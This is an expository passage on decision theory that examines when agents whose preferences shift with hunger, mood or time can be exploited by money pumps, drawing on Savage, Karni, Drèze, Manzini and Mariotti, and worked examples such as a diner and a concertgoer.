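# Coherence and exploitability of agents whose preferences shift with internal state

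## What are state-dependent preferences, and what does it mean to exploit them?

A state-dependent preference is one that varies with the condition of the agent, which may be a person, an animal or an artificial system. Hunger, mood, fatigue and the agent's current goal can all change which of two options it wants. Decision theory, the formal study of how beliefs, desires and choices should fit together, has a well-known test for whether an agent's preferences are coherent. They fail if someone could offer the agent a series of trades, each of which it would accept, that leaves it with less than it could have kept by refusing. The test is harder to apply when the agent's preferences keep shifting, because a change in preference can easily be mistaken for a contradiction.

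Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, describe a diner who sits down hungry and would rather have lamb than ice cream. Once she has eaten, she would rather have ice cream than coffee, and a little later she would choose coffee over lamb. With the times left out, these preferences run in a circle. Yet nobody thinks the diner irrational, since her condition changes between one choice and the next. All parties to the debate over rational choice, the three zoologists point out, expect consistent preferences only while the chooser's state and the properties of the options stay constant. (In the starling experiments that Schuck-Paim and colleagues published in 2004, apparent inconsistencies likewise came and went with differences in how much the birds had eaten.)

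The clause about the properties of the options matters too, because a choice can change even when the chooser's internal state does not. Schuck-Paim and colleagues borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a guest takes a mango from a basket of many mangos and one apple, but takes an apple when the basket holds equal numbers of both. The guest's appetite is the same in both cases, but taking the last apple is impolite, so "an apple" is a different option in each basket.

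### Preference, utility and expected utility

To prefer A to B is to find A more desirable, or more worth choosing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains choices, while a view popular among economists identifies preferences with the choices themselves. The difference matters in the diner's case because someone who recorded what she chose, but not when, would see a cycle in her choices and couldn't tell that it was harmless.

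A utility function assigns numbers to options so that the preferred option always has the higher number. By themselves such numbers convey only an order. To measure how much more an agent wants one thing than another, decision theorists look at its attitude to lotteries. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and would be equally happy with a trip to Bangkok or with a lottery that gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok has utility 3/4. That figure is the expected utility of the lottery, the sum of the utilities of its prizes, each multiplied by its probability:

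EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which agents rank lotteries in this way. They are the agents whose preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then it finds C at least as good as A.
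- Continuity: if the agent ranks B between A and C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: if the agent finds B at least as good as A, it still does so after someone mixes both with the same chance of the same third option.

An agent satisfies all four if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, as with temperature scales. An observer can describe such an agent as maximising expected utility whether or not it calculates anything.

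The four axioms constrain a single ranking. An agent could satisfy all of them at breakfast and again at supper while ranking the same options differently, and the theorem would then yield two utility functions, one per meal. The theorem does not settle whether the two functions must agree.

### The money pump

A cycle of preferences held at one time does violate transitivity. The classic argument that this is a fault is the money pump, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) credits to Donald Davidson, J. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes (1955). Suppose an agent steadily prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each strongly enough to pay a cent for the option it prefers. It starts with C. A trader offers it B for C and a cent, then A for B and a cent, then C for A and a cent, and the agent accepts each time. It now has C again and is three cents poorer, and the trader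 can repeat the cycle.

The diner, by contrast, never holds all three preferences at once. A trader who met her before the meal could sell her the lamb for her ice cream and a cent, but to complete the cycle he would have to wait for her appetite to change, and by then she might have eaten the food.

In the lecture chapter *Risk*, Schwarz locates the fault in choosing a dominated option rather than in losing money as such. A dominated option is worse than another available option in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Plain C, which the agent had at the start, dominates "C, less three cents."

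This simple pump fails against an agent that foresees the whole sequence of offers and reasons backwards from the last one (backward induction). At the third offer, the agent would trade A for C. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave it with C, three cents down, while refusing would leave it with B, one cent down. It prefers B to C, so it would refuse. Accepting the first offer therefore means getting B for a cent, which it prefers to keeping C. The agent buys B and makes no further trades.

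A reordered series of offers catches this agent as well. It now starts with A and faces up to three choices:

1. Pay one cent to keep A and end the matter, or go on.
2. Swap A for B and stop, or go on.
3. Swap A for C, or keep A.

At the last choice, the agent would take C, because it prefers C to A. At the middle choice, it would therefore compare B with C and take B. At the first choice, it therefore compares A minus a cent with B, and pays the cent. It could have kept A for free by declining every offer, but its preferences at the later choices would lead it to accept one.

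Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, requires more than a run of bad trades to show that an agent is irrational. A money-pump argument must describe a situation in which an otherwise rational agent pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew the decision problem in advance. This knowledge matters because losing to someone who knows more than you do need not be a sign of irrationality. The argument also needs several premises about rational choice, for instance that only the options still within reach bear on what to do next. A Dutch book is the equivalent in betting, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, and economists often use "money pump" and "Dutch book" interchangeably.

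In all of Gustafsson's cases the agent's preferences stay the same from the first choice to the last, so the argument does not transfer directly to an agent whose preferences change. It is also harder to say what counts as a loss for such an agent. The hungry diner and the full diner disagree about lamb, so one may regret a trade that the other was glad to make. That regret does not show that the agent has done worse by its preferences in every state. But if the agent prefers more money in every state, then ending up with the goods it started with and less money is worse by the preferences of every state it has passed through.

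### State of the world, state at outcome, state at choice

People use "it depends on the state" to describe several quite different situations, and which one an agent is in determines how much traders can exploit it.

In Leonard Savage's 1954 framework, the best-known theory of choice under uncertainty, an act leads to different outcomes in different states of the world. For example, a stroll without an umbrella is very comfortable (utility 10) if the day is dry and miserable (utility 0) if it rains, while a stroll with one is fairly comfortable (utility 8) either way. If the probability of rain is p, leaving the umbrella at home has expected utility 10(1 − p), so the agent should carry it whenever p is above 0.2. Although the umbrella's usefulness depends on the weather, the agent prefers a comfortable stroll to a miserable one in any weather. Its ranking of the outcomes never changes, so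 ordinary expected utility theory covers the case without adjustment.

The same plate of lamb is worth more to a hungry eater than to a full one. Its value depends on both the thing x and the agent's internal state s when it gets x, which a utility function of the form U(x, s) expresses. *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003) uses the same kind of function, with a state that may stand for an addiction built up by past behaviour or for a passing mood.

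Economists call this state-dependent utility, though by "state" they often mean any state of nature and not only a condition of the agent. Some cases are both. Xie, Wu and Zou (2026), in *Risk aversion with two risks for state-dependent utilities*, give the example of someone who, after a permanent injury, may assign a different utility to $1 million than when in good health. Expected utility needs only a small amendment, with each outcome valued at the state in which it arrives:

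p(s₁)U(x₁, s₁) + p(s₂)U(x₂, s₂) + …

A risk-averse person with state-dependent preferences may turn down full insurance even at an actuarially fair price, according to a 1977 result by Cook and Graham that Xie and colleagues cite. Full insurance would leave her with the same amount of money whether she is healthy or injured. If an extra dollar would do her less good once injured, she may sensibly prefer to buy less insurance and have more to spend while healthy.

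One of Savage's axioms, State Neutrality, rules out such dependence by requiring the ranking of outcomes to be the same whichever state is actual. The usual remedy is to describe outcomes more fully. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone choosing whether to buy lemonade or cocoa for the weekend. Lemonade is better on hot days than on cold ones, so the outcome should be described as "I drink lemonade in hot weather". The same remedy works for internal states. The diner's evening contains six outcomes, including lamb while hungry and lamb some time after dinner. She compares them in three pairs that have no outcome in common, so her preferences don't form a cycle.

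A buyer would pay $60 for a ticket to a concert next month if she is cheerful when she buys it, but $20 if she is gloomy. Her mood will have worn off long before the concert, so what she would get and her state when she gets it are the same in both cases. Only her ranking of tickets against money differs. This is written as U_s(x), where s is the state at the time of choice and each state may have its own utility function. Describing the concert more fully does not capture the difference, because the concert is the same.

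The dinner example cannot separate these two kinds of dependence, because the diner eats what she picks straight away and so her state at choice is the same as her state at outcome. To separate them, someone would have to ask her before dinner, while she is still hungry, what she would like after it. If she asks for ice cream rather than coffee just after the meal, and coffee rather than lamb a little later, her preferences depend on her state at outcome. If she orders more lamb for the end of the evening because she is hungry now, they depend on her state at choice.

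Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind that Read and van Leeuwen ran in 1998. Office workers chose a snack that they would receive a week later, either late in the afternoon, when they could expect to be hungry, or right after lunch. They made the choice at one of the same two times of day. The table gives the percentage who chose an unhealthy snack, such as crisps or a chocolate bar, over fruit.

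| | Hungry at delivery | Full at delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

The differences along the rows show the effect of the state at outcome, which was 36 percentage points among those who chose while hungry and 30 among those who chose while full. The differences down the columns show the effect of the state at choice, which was 22 and 16 points in the two columns. An agent whose preferences fitted U(x, s), and who predicted its future hunger correctly, would choose the same way in both rows. These office workers did not, although most of the variation followed the hunger they could expect to feel.

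Loewenstein and colleagues interpret the difference between the rows as a mistake in prediction. In their model, a person in state s′ who tries to predict how much she will enjoy c in state s arrives at

(1 − α)u(c, s) + αu(c, s′),

where α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0 she predicts correctly, and only the state at outcome counts. At α = 1 she assumes that her tastes will stay exactly as they are, and only the state at choice counts. On this account she has one true utility function throughout and misjudges it. A person might also really care about different things in different moods, with no misjudgement involved, and U_s(x) covers that case as well. The notation records that the ranking moves, whatever moved it.

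A mood can also change beliefs without changing preferences. The gloomy buyer may value a good concert as highly as ever and simply think a good one less likely. Her choices may not reveal whether her beliefs or her preferences have changed. Suppose she gives each of two states a probability of 1/2. If the first probability falls to 1/4 and every utility in that state doubles, while the second rises to 3/4 and every utility in that state falls by a third, each product of probability and utility stays the same. Every option therefore keeps its expected utility, and she makes the same choices. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) states the general result that, once utilities may vary with the state, any belief that gives every state some probability fits the same preferences with suitable utilities. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, describes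 this as a threat to the idea that choices reveal beliefs. He rejects the prevailing view that the problem is solvable only where the decision-maker can influence which state comes about.

A trader can ignore all this because he only needs to know which offers the buyer will accept. It matters more to anyone who wants to say what, if anything, she has done wrong. If becoming gloomier about the concert without new evidence is a fault, it is a fault in her beliefs, and an argument about the structure of her preferences would not address it.

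### Plans and later preferences

An agent is dynamically inconsistent when its preferences over the same remaining options change over time. For example, a diner is inconsistent if she orders lamb for later in the meal while hungry, then wants to swap it for coffee. A change in appetite alone doesn't make her inconsistent. If she asks in advance for ice cream after her meal and still wants it when the time comes, her plan already allowed for the change. Loewenstein and colleagues give a less trivial example, in which a stressed undergraduate takes up smoking and plans to quit at graduation, but underestimates how addictive cigarettes are and keeps smoking after graduating.

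This kind of inconsistency differs from a cycle. The smoker may have a transitive ranking every day, but not always the same one, whereas the agent in the money pump has a single, unchanging set of cyclic preferences. Preferences can also be inconsistent over time without a change of mood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how people who discount the future can prefer a large late reward to a small early one while both are far off, then switch when the small one is close. For example, a person may always intend to save for retirement but spend the money each time the moment comes.

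How well such an agent does depends on how it plans. The standard illustration is Ulysses, who must sail past the island of the Sirens. Before he reaches it, his first choice is to hear them sing and sail home a free man. His second choice is to get home after the humiliation of being tied to the mast, and his last is to stay on the island for good. Once he hears the song, he will want to stay.

A naive chooser plans as if its present preferences will last. Naive Ulysses sails past unbound, fully intending to continue home, and stays on the island, the worst of the three outcomes by the ranking he set out with. (Naivety in this sense is not quite short-sightedness. Gustafsson reserves the word "myopic" for an agent that treats each choice as if it were the only one it will ever make, whereas a naive agent does form a plan and only fails to ask whether it will keep to it.)

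A sophisticated chooser correctly predicts its later choices and picks its best option given those predictions. Sophisticated Ulysses predicts that sailing unbound would lead him to the island, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. Most people would call this wise, but the outcome is still dominated, because getting home humiliated is worse in one respect than getting home without humiliation and better in none.

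A resolute chooser carries out its earlier plan even when its later preferences favour something else. A resolute Ulysses would sail past the Sirens unbound, hear the song, want to stay, and go home anyway, which is the outcome he most wanted at the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on decision theory questions whether this description is coherent, because choosing against all of one's current preferences seems to defy the notion of preference. It argues that if Ulysses values keeping his word to himself, that value is one of his preferences, and the song changed them less than the story suggests.

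## When do shifting preferences amount to one fixed utility function?

The hungry diner and the gloomy concertgoer each want different things at different times, but the diner may have the same utility function throughout. We can tell the two cases apart by listing every pair (x, t), where x is an outcome and t is the agent's internal state when it gets x, and having the agent rank the whole list once in each state it might choose in. If the ranking is always the same, the agent has one fixed utility function U(x, t), and its choices vary only because different pairs are available. If the ranking changes with the state at choice, no function of x and t alone fits all its choices.

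The diner's preferences fit one fixed utility function if, whether she is currently hungry or full, she prefers lamb to ice cream for times when she is hungry and ice cream to lamb for times when she is full. The concertgoer's preferences don't fit one, because she buys a $40 ticket when cheerful but keeps her money when gloomy, even though the concert and her mood on the night would be the same either way.

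The list has to include comparisons between states as well as within them. The office workers in Read and van Leeuwen's experiment compared snacks for a single delivery time, which covers only part of the ranking. Suppose a woman always prefers more money to less, whether she is healthy or injured. When cheerful, she values an extra dollar equally in both conditions, but when anxious, she values it twice as much if she is injured. If asked about either condition alone, she would give the same answers in both moods. Yet she would buy more insurance when anxious, even though her estimate of the risk is the same.

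For expected utility, the agent must also rank lotteries over the pairs. The traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam might keep that order in every mood and still change his attitude to risk. On a calm day he is indifferent between Bangkok and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff (with Amsterdam otherwise), but on a nervous day the chance of Cardiff must be 9/10 for him to be indifferent. If Cardiff has utility 1 and Amsterdam 0, Bangkok's utility has risen from 3/4 to 9/10. If an agent ranks all the lotteries the same way in every state, and the ranking satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, its utility functions in any two states can differ only in their zero point and unit. The lotteries should come with stated chances, so that the agent's own beliefs don't affect the ranking. Someone who becomes pessimistic when gloomy, but whose values don't change, would then still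 count as having one fixed utility function.

### Spending over time

Economists apply a similar condition to consumers. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, state it for someone who divides her wealth over three periods. In period 1 her utility function is U⁽¹⁾(c₁, c₂, c₃), where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the amounts she consumes in each period. In period 2 it is U⁽²⁾(c₂, c₃ | c₁), which covers only the remaining periods but may depend on what she has already consumed. According to a 1973 result by Blackorby and colleagues, her tastes do not change if and only if, for every fixed amount c₁, there is a strictly increasing function T such that

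U⁽¹⁾(c₁, c₂, c₃) = T(U⁽²⁾(c₂, c₃ | c₁)).

A strictly increasing function preserves the order of numbers, so the condition means that, once past consumption is fixed, she ranks the remaining plans in the same order at both dates. Blackorby and colleagues also proved that this is necessary and sufficient for her to carry out her original plan, without wanting to revise it, at all prices and levels of wealth.

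A consumer who forms habits can meet the condition. Suppose she gets used to what she consumed in period 1, so that in period 2 she enjoys only what exceeds half that amount:

U⁽¹⁾ = v(c₁) + ln(c₂ − c₁/2) + ln c₃,

where v(c₁) is her enjoyment in period 1. In period 2 she has the same function without the first term. Give her a choice between consuming 3 in each remaining period and consuming 2 followed by 5. If she consumed 2 in period 1, she prefers the even split, since (3 − 1) × 3 = 6 and (2 − 1) × 5 = 5. If she consumed only 1/2, she prefers to wait for the larger amount, by 8.75 to 8.25. Her past has changed what she wants, but she could have said in advance which plan she would want after each amount, and she would have been right. Her habit is part of the state at outcome.

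Compare a consumer who gives full weight to the present period and half weight to every later one. In period 1 she maximises ln c₁ + ½ ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃, and in period 2 she maximises ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃. At first she would rather have 2 followed by 5 than 3 followed by 3, because she ranks the last two periods by the product c₂c₃, which is 10 for one plan and 9 for the other. In period 2 she ranks them by c₂²c₃, and now the even split wins by 27 to 20. No increasing function can turn one of these rankings into the other, so her tastes have changed. (Some consumers whose tastes change nevertheless spend as if they had a single fixed utility function, which Selden and Wei call effective consistency.)

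### Savage's axioms and Aumann's objection

Both conditions presuppose that someone can find out what an outcome is worth to the agent in each state. An observer who follows Savage has much less information, because he must infer both the agent's beliefs and its utilities from its choices among acts. Savage inferred beliefs from bets. If you would rather win $100 on event E than on event F, you presumably think E is more likely.

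That inference works only if $100 is worth the same in both events. Savage's axioms P3 and P4 impose part of this requirement:

- P3, the State Neutrality axiom: the agent ranks prizes the same way within every event that it thinks possible.
- P4: an agent that would rather bet on E than on F for one prize would also rather bet on E than on F for any other prize.

Karni, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2022), in *David Schmeidler's contributions to decision theory*, give an example of what this excludes. Someone who lives in a cold place prefers a fur coat to a short-sleeved shirt, but would prefer the shirt if temperatures soared. Suppose she gives a heatwave a probability of 30% and a hard freeze 20%. If the prizes are $100 and $10, she will want the $100 to come with the heatwave. If they are the coat and the shirt, she will want the coat to come with the freeze. These choices violate both axioms,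 and an observer who inferred her beliefs from the second bet would wrongly conclude that she thinks the freeze is more likely.

Karni and colleagues describe a harder case that the economist Robert Aumann raised in a letter to Leonard Savage, dated 8 January 1971 and published in 1987. A man loves his wife, who needs an operation that she has an even chance of surviving. He can bet $100 on her survival or on a coin toss. Although he thinks the two equally likely, he may well bet on her survival, because the money would be almost worthless to him if she died. Aumann concluded that nothing in this man's situation is a consequence in Savage's sense, a thing whose value stays the same in every state.

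His bet can badly mislead an observer. Let p be the probability he gives to his wife's survival, and suppose $100 is worth v to him if she survives and nothing if she doesn't. Betting on her survival is worth pv. Betting on the coin is worth only ½pv, because he must win the toss and she must also survive. He will therefore bet on her survival even if he gives it one chance in a hundred, and an observer who applies Savage's method will conclude that he thinks her survival is more likely than heads.

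If the money is worthless after her death, he violates P3, since he no longer prefers $100 to nothing in that event. But if money keeps a tenth of its value, he prefers more money to less in both events and satisfies P3 and P4. With an even chance of survival, a dollar if she lives counts ten times as much in his choices as a dollar if she dies. Savage's theorem would then imply that he assigns a 10/11 probability to her living.

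### Why bets do not reveal beliefs

P3 and P4 therefore exclude some kinds of state-dependent utility, such as the reversal between coat and shirt. But as Baccelli explains, they cannot exclude state-dependence that raises or lowers the utility of every prize in a given state by the same factor.

Take a woman who thinks the probability of rain is 1/3, and to whom a dollar is worth twice as much in the rain as on a dry day, perhaps because she would need a taxi. For a bet that pays a dollars if it rains and b dollars if it stays dry, her expected utility is

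⅓ × 2a + ⅔ × b = ⅔(a + b).

Her brother thinks the probability of rain is 1/2 and values a dollar equally in any weather. For him, the same bet has expected utility

½ × a + ½ × b = ½(a + b).

Both prefer whichever bet has the larger total a + b, so they will agree about every bet on the weather, although they disagree about the weather itself. If the observer assumes that money has a constant value, he will be right about the brother and wrong about the sister.

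Savage's theorem yields a unique probability because it takes the utility function to be the same in every state. Edi Karni, in a passage that Baccelli quotes, calls this a convention that the axioms do not imply and that has no consequences for choice. Baccelli borrows an illustration from Schervish and colleagues (1990) in which prizes come in two currencies whose exchange rate depends on the event. In the rain example, suppose a crown buys two pounds if it rains and one pound if it stays dry. The sister's twin has the same belief about the rain as the sister, but values a pound equally in any weather. An observer who assumes that pounds have a stable value will infer from the twin's bets that she gives rain a probability of 1/3, while one who assumes that crowns do will infer 1/2. Both assumptions fit her choices, so an observer cannot tell from them which currency is stable.

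Bets on the agent's own condition, such as whether it will be ill next month, raise the same difficulty. The observer cannot tell how much the agent values $100 when ill compared with when well. An agent that only chooses among bets never has to make that comparison in isolation, because it cannot also choose which state to be in.

### Influence and hypothetical choices

The economist Jacques Drèze responded by studying agents that can influence which state comes about. Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, gives the example of a manager who can recommend for or against the promotion of a colleague's employee, and so move the chance of promotion anywhere between 1/4 and 3/4. An observer sees her bets but not her recommendations. For each bet, she picks the recommendation that gives her the highest expected utility, and she compares bets by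 that maximum.

Such an agent can make choices that standard theory rules out. Suppose a coin toss will determine whether the manager gets $100 if the employee is promoted or $100 if he is not. If the coin is tossed before she makes her recommendation, she can recommend the outcome that pays her, and she has a 3/4 chance of winning. If it is tossed after the promotion decision, her recommendation cannot help her and her chance is 1/2. She would therefore pay to have the coin tossed early. Anscombe and Aumann's "reversal of order" axiom requires her to be indifferent between the two timings. Drèze weakened this axiom in *Espérance morale avec risque moral*.

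A case with an internal state shows how influence can separate belief from value. By snacking or not snacking, an eater can set her chance of being hungry at supper anywhere between 1/4 and 3/4. She doesn't mind hunger for its own sake, but a meal voucher is worth twice as much to her when she is hungry. A bet pays her a vouchers if she is hungry and b vouchers if she is full. When 2a is greater than b, she skips the snack, and the bet is worth

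¾ × 2a + ¼ × b.

When 2a is less than b, she snacks, and the bet is worth

¼ × 2a + ¾ × b.

In the first range, an extra voucher when hungry makes up for losing six when full. In the second, it makes up for losing only two-thirds of a voucher. An observer who offers her enough bets will find that this rate jumps at b = 2a, where she doesn't care whether she ends up hungry or full. One voucher when hungry must therefore be worth as much to her as two when full. Dividing the two rates by 2 gives 3 and 1/3, the odds of hunger when she skips the snack and when she eats it, so the observer can recover both her beliefs and her utilities from her choices alone.

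This method works only under certain conditions. If she dislikes hunger so much that no voucher on offer would make her skip the snack, the observer never sees the jump. Drèze also assumes that she neither likes nor dislikes the actions themselves. Karni's work on influence drops that assumption but requires that the observer can see the actions. Baccelli argues that when utility depends on the state, influence is not enough in general to reveal beliefs. The method still suits hunger and fatigue better than the weather, since people have some control over how hungry or tired they are.

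Karni's other approach, which he developed with David Schmeidler, is to ask about choices that nobody could actually offer. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, set out to derive probabilities over states and the utility of consequences together. The agent ranks ordinary acts, and it also ranks hypothetical lotteries whose prizes are pairs of an outcome and a state. The eater might have to compare these two lotteries:

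- a 1/2 chance of being hungry with two vouchers, and a 1/2 chance of being full with none
- a 1/2 chance of being hungry with none, and a 1/2 chance of being full with four

Her indifference shows that two vouchers when hungry are worth as much to her as four when full. Because the question specifies the chances of being hungry or full, her own opinion about how hungry she will be doesn't affect her answer. The observer can then recover her beliefs from her ordinary bets by dividing out the value of a voucher in each state. This works only if she ranks prizes within each state the same way whether the choice is real or hypothetical.

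The results depend on which hypothetical questions the agent is asked. In a version that Karni and Schmeidler published with Karl Vind in 1983, the theorist picked one set of chances for the states and used it in every hypothetical lottery. Karni and colleagues report that the beliefs this version yielded depended on the chances picked. Karni and Schmeidler's original version, unpublished until 2016, lets the chances vary between lotteries. It yields a single probability for each state and a state-dependent utility function that is unique apart from its zero point and unit.

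The drawback is that the observer must rely on what people say about imaginary choices, which Savage aimed to avoid. The survey *State-dependent utility and decision theory* accepts hypothetical preferences for agents who cannot influence the state, because their real choices do not identify their beliefs. The drawback is worth accepting when the question is whether shifting preferences come from one utility function. Karni and Schmeidler's lotteries are over pairs (x, t), so an observer could ask the same person to rank them when she is hungry and again when she is full, and see directly whether her ranking had changed.

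### Can redescription save any pattern of choice?

If a theorist may include the agent's hunger in the description of an outcome, it is hard to say what should be left out. A single utility function can represent even the concertgoer's choices, which seemed to need two, if outcomes are described finely enough to distinguish a concert for which she bought the ticket cheerfully from one for which she bought it gloomily. The function can then value the first at $60 and the second at $20. Cyclic preferences can be redescribed in the same way. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can be said to prefer "A instead of B" to "B instead of A", and likewise for the other two pairs. Its preferences over these six outcomes need not form a cycle.

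Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has taken this to its limit in arguing against predictions about artificial agents. If an outcome is the complete history of everything an agent observes and does, we can assign a utility of 1 to every history in which the agent acts as it is disposed to act, and 0 to all the others. Every agent maximises the function constructed for it in this way, even one that pays a cent to go round the same circle of trades all day. So if any feature of a situation may count as part of the outcome, knowing that an agent maximises some utility function doesn't help us predict what it will do.

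The philosopher John Broome proposed in the early 1990s that two outcomes should count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His example is Maurice, who would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, rather stay at home than visit Rome, and rather go mountaineering than stay at home. Mountains frighten him and sightseeing bores him, but he thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could be climbing. By his reasoning, staying at home after turning down Rome is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down mountaineering. Cowardice might justify treating these outcomes as different, but the mood in which someone paid for a concert ticket probably wouldn't, since she will hear the same music from the same seat.

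Broome's rule requires a judgement about which things are worth caring about. Many decision theorists hold that rationality governs only how preferences fit together, so they cannot use the rule without giving up that view. They could rely instead on what the agent herself cares about. If the concertgoer would pay nothing, in either mood, to have bought her ticket cheerfully, with everything else about the evening unchanged, then she does not value her mood at the time of purchase, and a utility function that includes it misdescribes her.

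Redescription also requires one function to describe her in both moods. If that function assigns $60 to a ticket she buys cheerfully and $20 to a ticket she buys gloomily, then while cheerful she should agree that $40 would be too much to pay on a gloomy day, and be content for her gloomy self to turn the ticket down. If she instead asks a friend to make sure she buys it when gloomy, her cheerful and gloomy rankings disagree even about the redescribed outcomes. The diner does not have this problem, because while hungry she can happily agree that she will want ice cream after the meal.

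### What unpredictable moods leave testable

Someone who has only a record of choices cannot put such questions to the agent, but can fix a list of outcomes before looking at the record and limit how many moods the agent may have. These limits rule out some patterns of choice. The summary of *Moody Choice* (2010) describes two models in which some patterns are impossible even though moods are completely unpredictable. The revised version, *State dependent choice* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2015), assumes that the agent's psychological state determines how urgently it seeks each attribute of the options. This model allows more patterns than ordinary rational choice does but still restricts the data, and Manzini and Mariotti apply it to puzzles about how long taxi drivers work.

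The restrictions are easiest to see in a simpler model from Manzini and Mariotti's *Dual Random Utility Maximisation* (2016). The agent has two possible states and a strict ranking of the options in each. It is in one state with probability α and the other with probability 1 − α, whatever is on the menu. The observer sees how often the agent picks each option from each menu, but not which state it is in.

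Suppose a canteen customer arrives hungry on 70% of days and full on the rest. When hungry, he prefers lamb to ice cream and ice cream to coffee. When full, his ranking is reversed. Over many visits he would choose as follows.

| Menu | Lamb | Ice cream | Coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamb, ice cream | 70% | 30% | – |
| Lamb, coffee | 70% | – | 30% |
| Ice cream, coffee | – | 70% | 30% |
| All three | 70% | 0% | 30% |

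Manzini and Mariotti prove that, as long as the two states are not equally likely, choices fit the model if and only if they satisfy three conditions:

- Regularity: adding options to a menu never makes the agent more likely to pick an option that was already there.
- Constant Expansion: if the agent picks an option with the same probability from two menus, it picks it with that probability from the two menus combined.
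- Negative Expansion: if the agent picks an option with different probabilities from two menus, and both are below 1, it never picks that option from the two menus combined.

Lamb illustrates Constant Expansion. The customer chooses it over ice cream 70% of the time and over coffee 70% of the time, so he must be choosing it in the same state both times, and in that state he also chooses it when all three are on the menu. Ice cream illustrates Negative Expansion. He chooses it over lamb 30% of the time and over coffee 70% of the time, so he prefers it to lamb in one state and to coffee in the other. In each state the full menu contains something he likes better, so he never chooses ice cream from it. If he did so even one day in ten, two fixed rankings with fixed odds could not explain his choices.

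The agent therefore never picks more than two different options from any menu, and the only possible choice probabilities are 0, α, 1 − α and 1. Finding only those values in the data is not enough. Manzini and Mariotti construct a case in which an agent picks option a two-thirds of the time against b, one-third of the time against d, and one-third of the time when all three are available. These probabilities take the allowed values and satisfy Regularity, but the choices violate Negative Expansion.

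Two equally likely states need separate treatment, because a 50% share could come from either one. If the customer were hungry on exactly half his visits, he would choose ice cream over lamb half the time and over coffee half the time, but never when all three were on the menu. In this case, Constant Expansion applies only to options that the agent still sometimes picks from the combined menu. Manzini and Mariotti add a condition called Contraction Consistency. If adding b to a menu makes the agent less likely to pick a, then adding b to any smaller menu that contains a must also make the agent less likely to pick a.

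Moods may also depend on the menu. The smell of lamb could make the customer hungry, and a tempting dish could make an impulsive state more likely. Manzini and Mariotti therefore let the odds of the two states vary freely from one menu to another. Regularity can then fail, but there are still limits on which dishes he can pick always, sometimes or never. If he sometimes picks a dish from a large menu, he must sometimes pick it from any smaller menu that includes it, and if he always picks it from the large menu, he must always pick it from the smaller one. If he sometimes picks a newly added dish, there must be another dish that he used to pick always and now doesn't, or used to pick sometimes and now never does.

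These results answer the objection that mood can explain any choice, but they do not show that the agent has one fixed utility function. Like the diner, the canteen customer eats what he picks straight away, so unless someone makes him order in advance, his choices cannot show whether he has one.

The restrictions also weaken as the number of states grows. Suppose an agent has three equally likely states, in which it ranks three options A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B. Two-thirds of the time, it will pick A over B, and it will pick B over C and C over A equally often. Its most frequent choices form a cycle, although its ranking in each state is transitive. This cannot happen with two states and fixed odds. Even with many states, Regularity holds as long as the menu does not affect the odds. But if each option has a separate state in which the agent likes it best, and the odds of each state can depend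 on the menu in any way, the model can fit any pattern of choices.

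## When can a trader profit from a change of preference?

A trader can sometimes sell to an agent in one mood and buy back from it in another, making a profit each time the moods recur. Suppose a concertgoer's moods swing a little less widely than in the earlier example. The concert is a month away, and today's mood will not affect how much she enjoys it. She will pay up to $60 for a ticket when she is elated and will sell it for anything above $40 when she is low.

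The trader sells her a ticket for $55 while she is elated and buys it back for $45 once she is low. He has gained $10 from her and has his ticket back, so he can repeat the cycle the next time her mood lifts. After six cycles she still has no ticket and has lost $60, the most that a ticket was ever worth to her.

She buys the ticket for $5 less than the most she would pay, and later sells it for $5 more than she then thinks it is worth. She gains $10 by her valuations at the time of each trade, but she ends the cycle with $10 less than she started with. The $20 difference is the fall in her valuation while she owned the ticket. She is worse off than when she started by the preferences of either mood.

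Food that she buys when hungry and eats at once is different. Suppose a plate of lamb is worth $15 to her when she is hungry and $4 when she is full, and a street vendor charges her $12. He may profit from her hunger, but she gets what she paid for. An hour later she would not pay $12 for another plate, but she can still agree that the first one was worth $15 to her. The vendor cannot buy that plate back, because she has eaten it.

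In general, a trader cannot pump an agent that predicts its own states correctly and has one fixed, transitive ranking of outcomes paired with the states in which they arrive. The agent accepts a trade only if it ranks the new plan at least as high as its current one. It ranks having the same goods at the same times but less money below its original plan, so no series of trades can leave it there.

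### A pump that needs only the passage of time

David Laibson's *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (2018) works through a case in which the consumer's mood does not change. She has 3 units to consume on day 1, 2 on day 2 and 1 on day 3, written (3, 2, 1). Like the consumer in the earlier example of changing tastes, she gives full weight to the present day and half weight to every later day, which economists call present bias. She is also naive, meaning she does not expect her ranking of days 2 and 3 to change.

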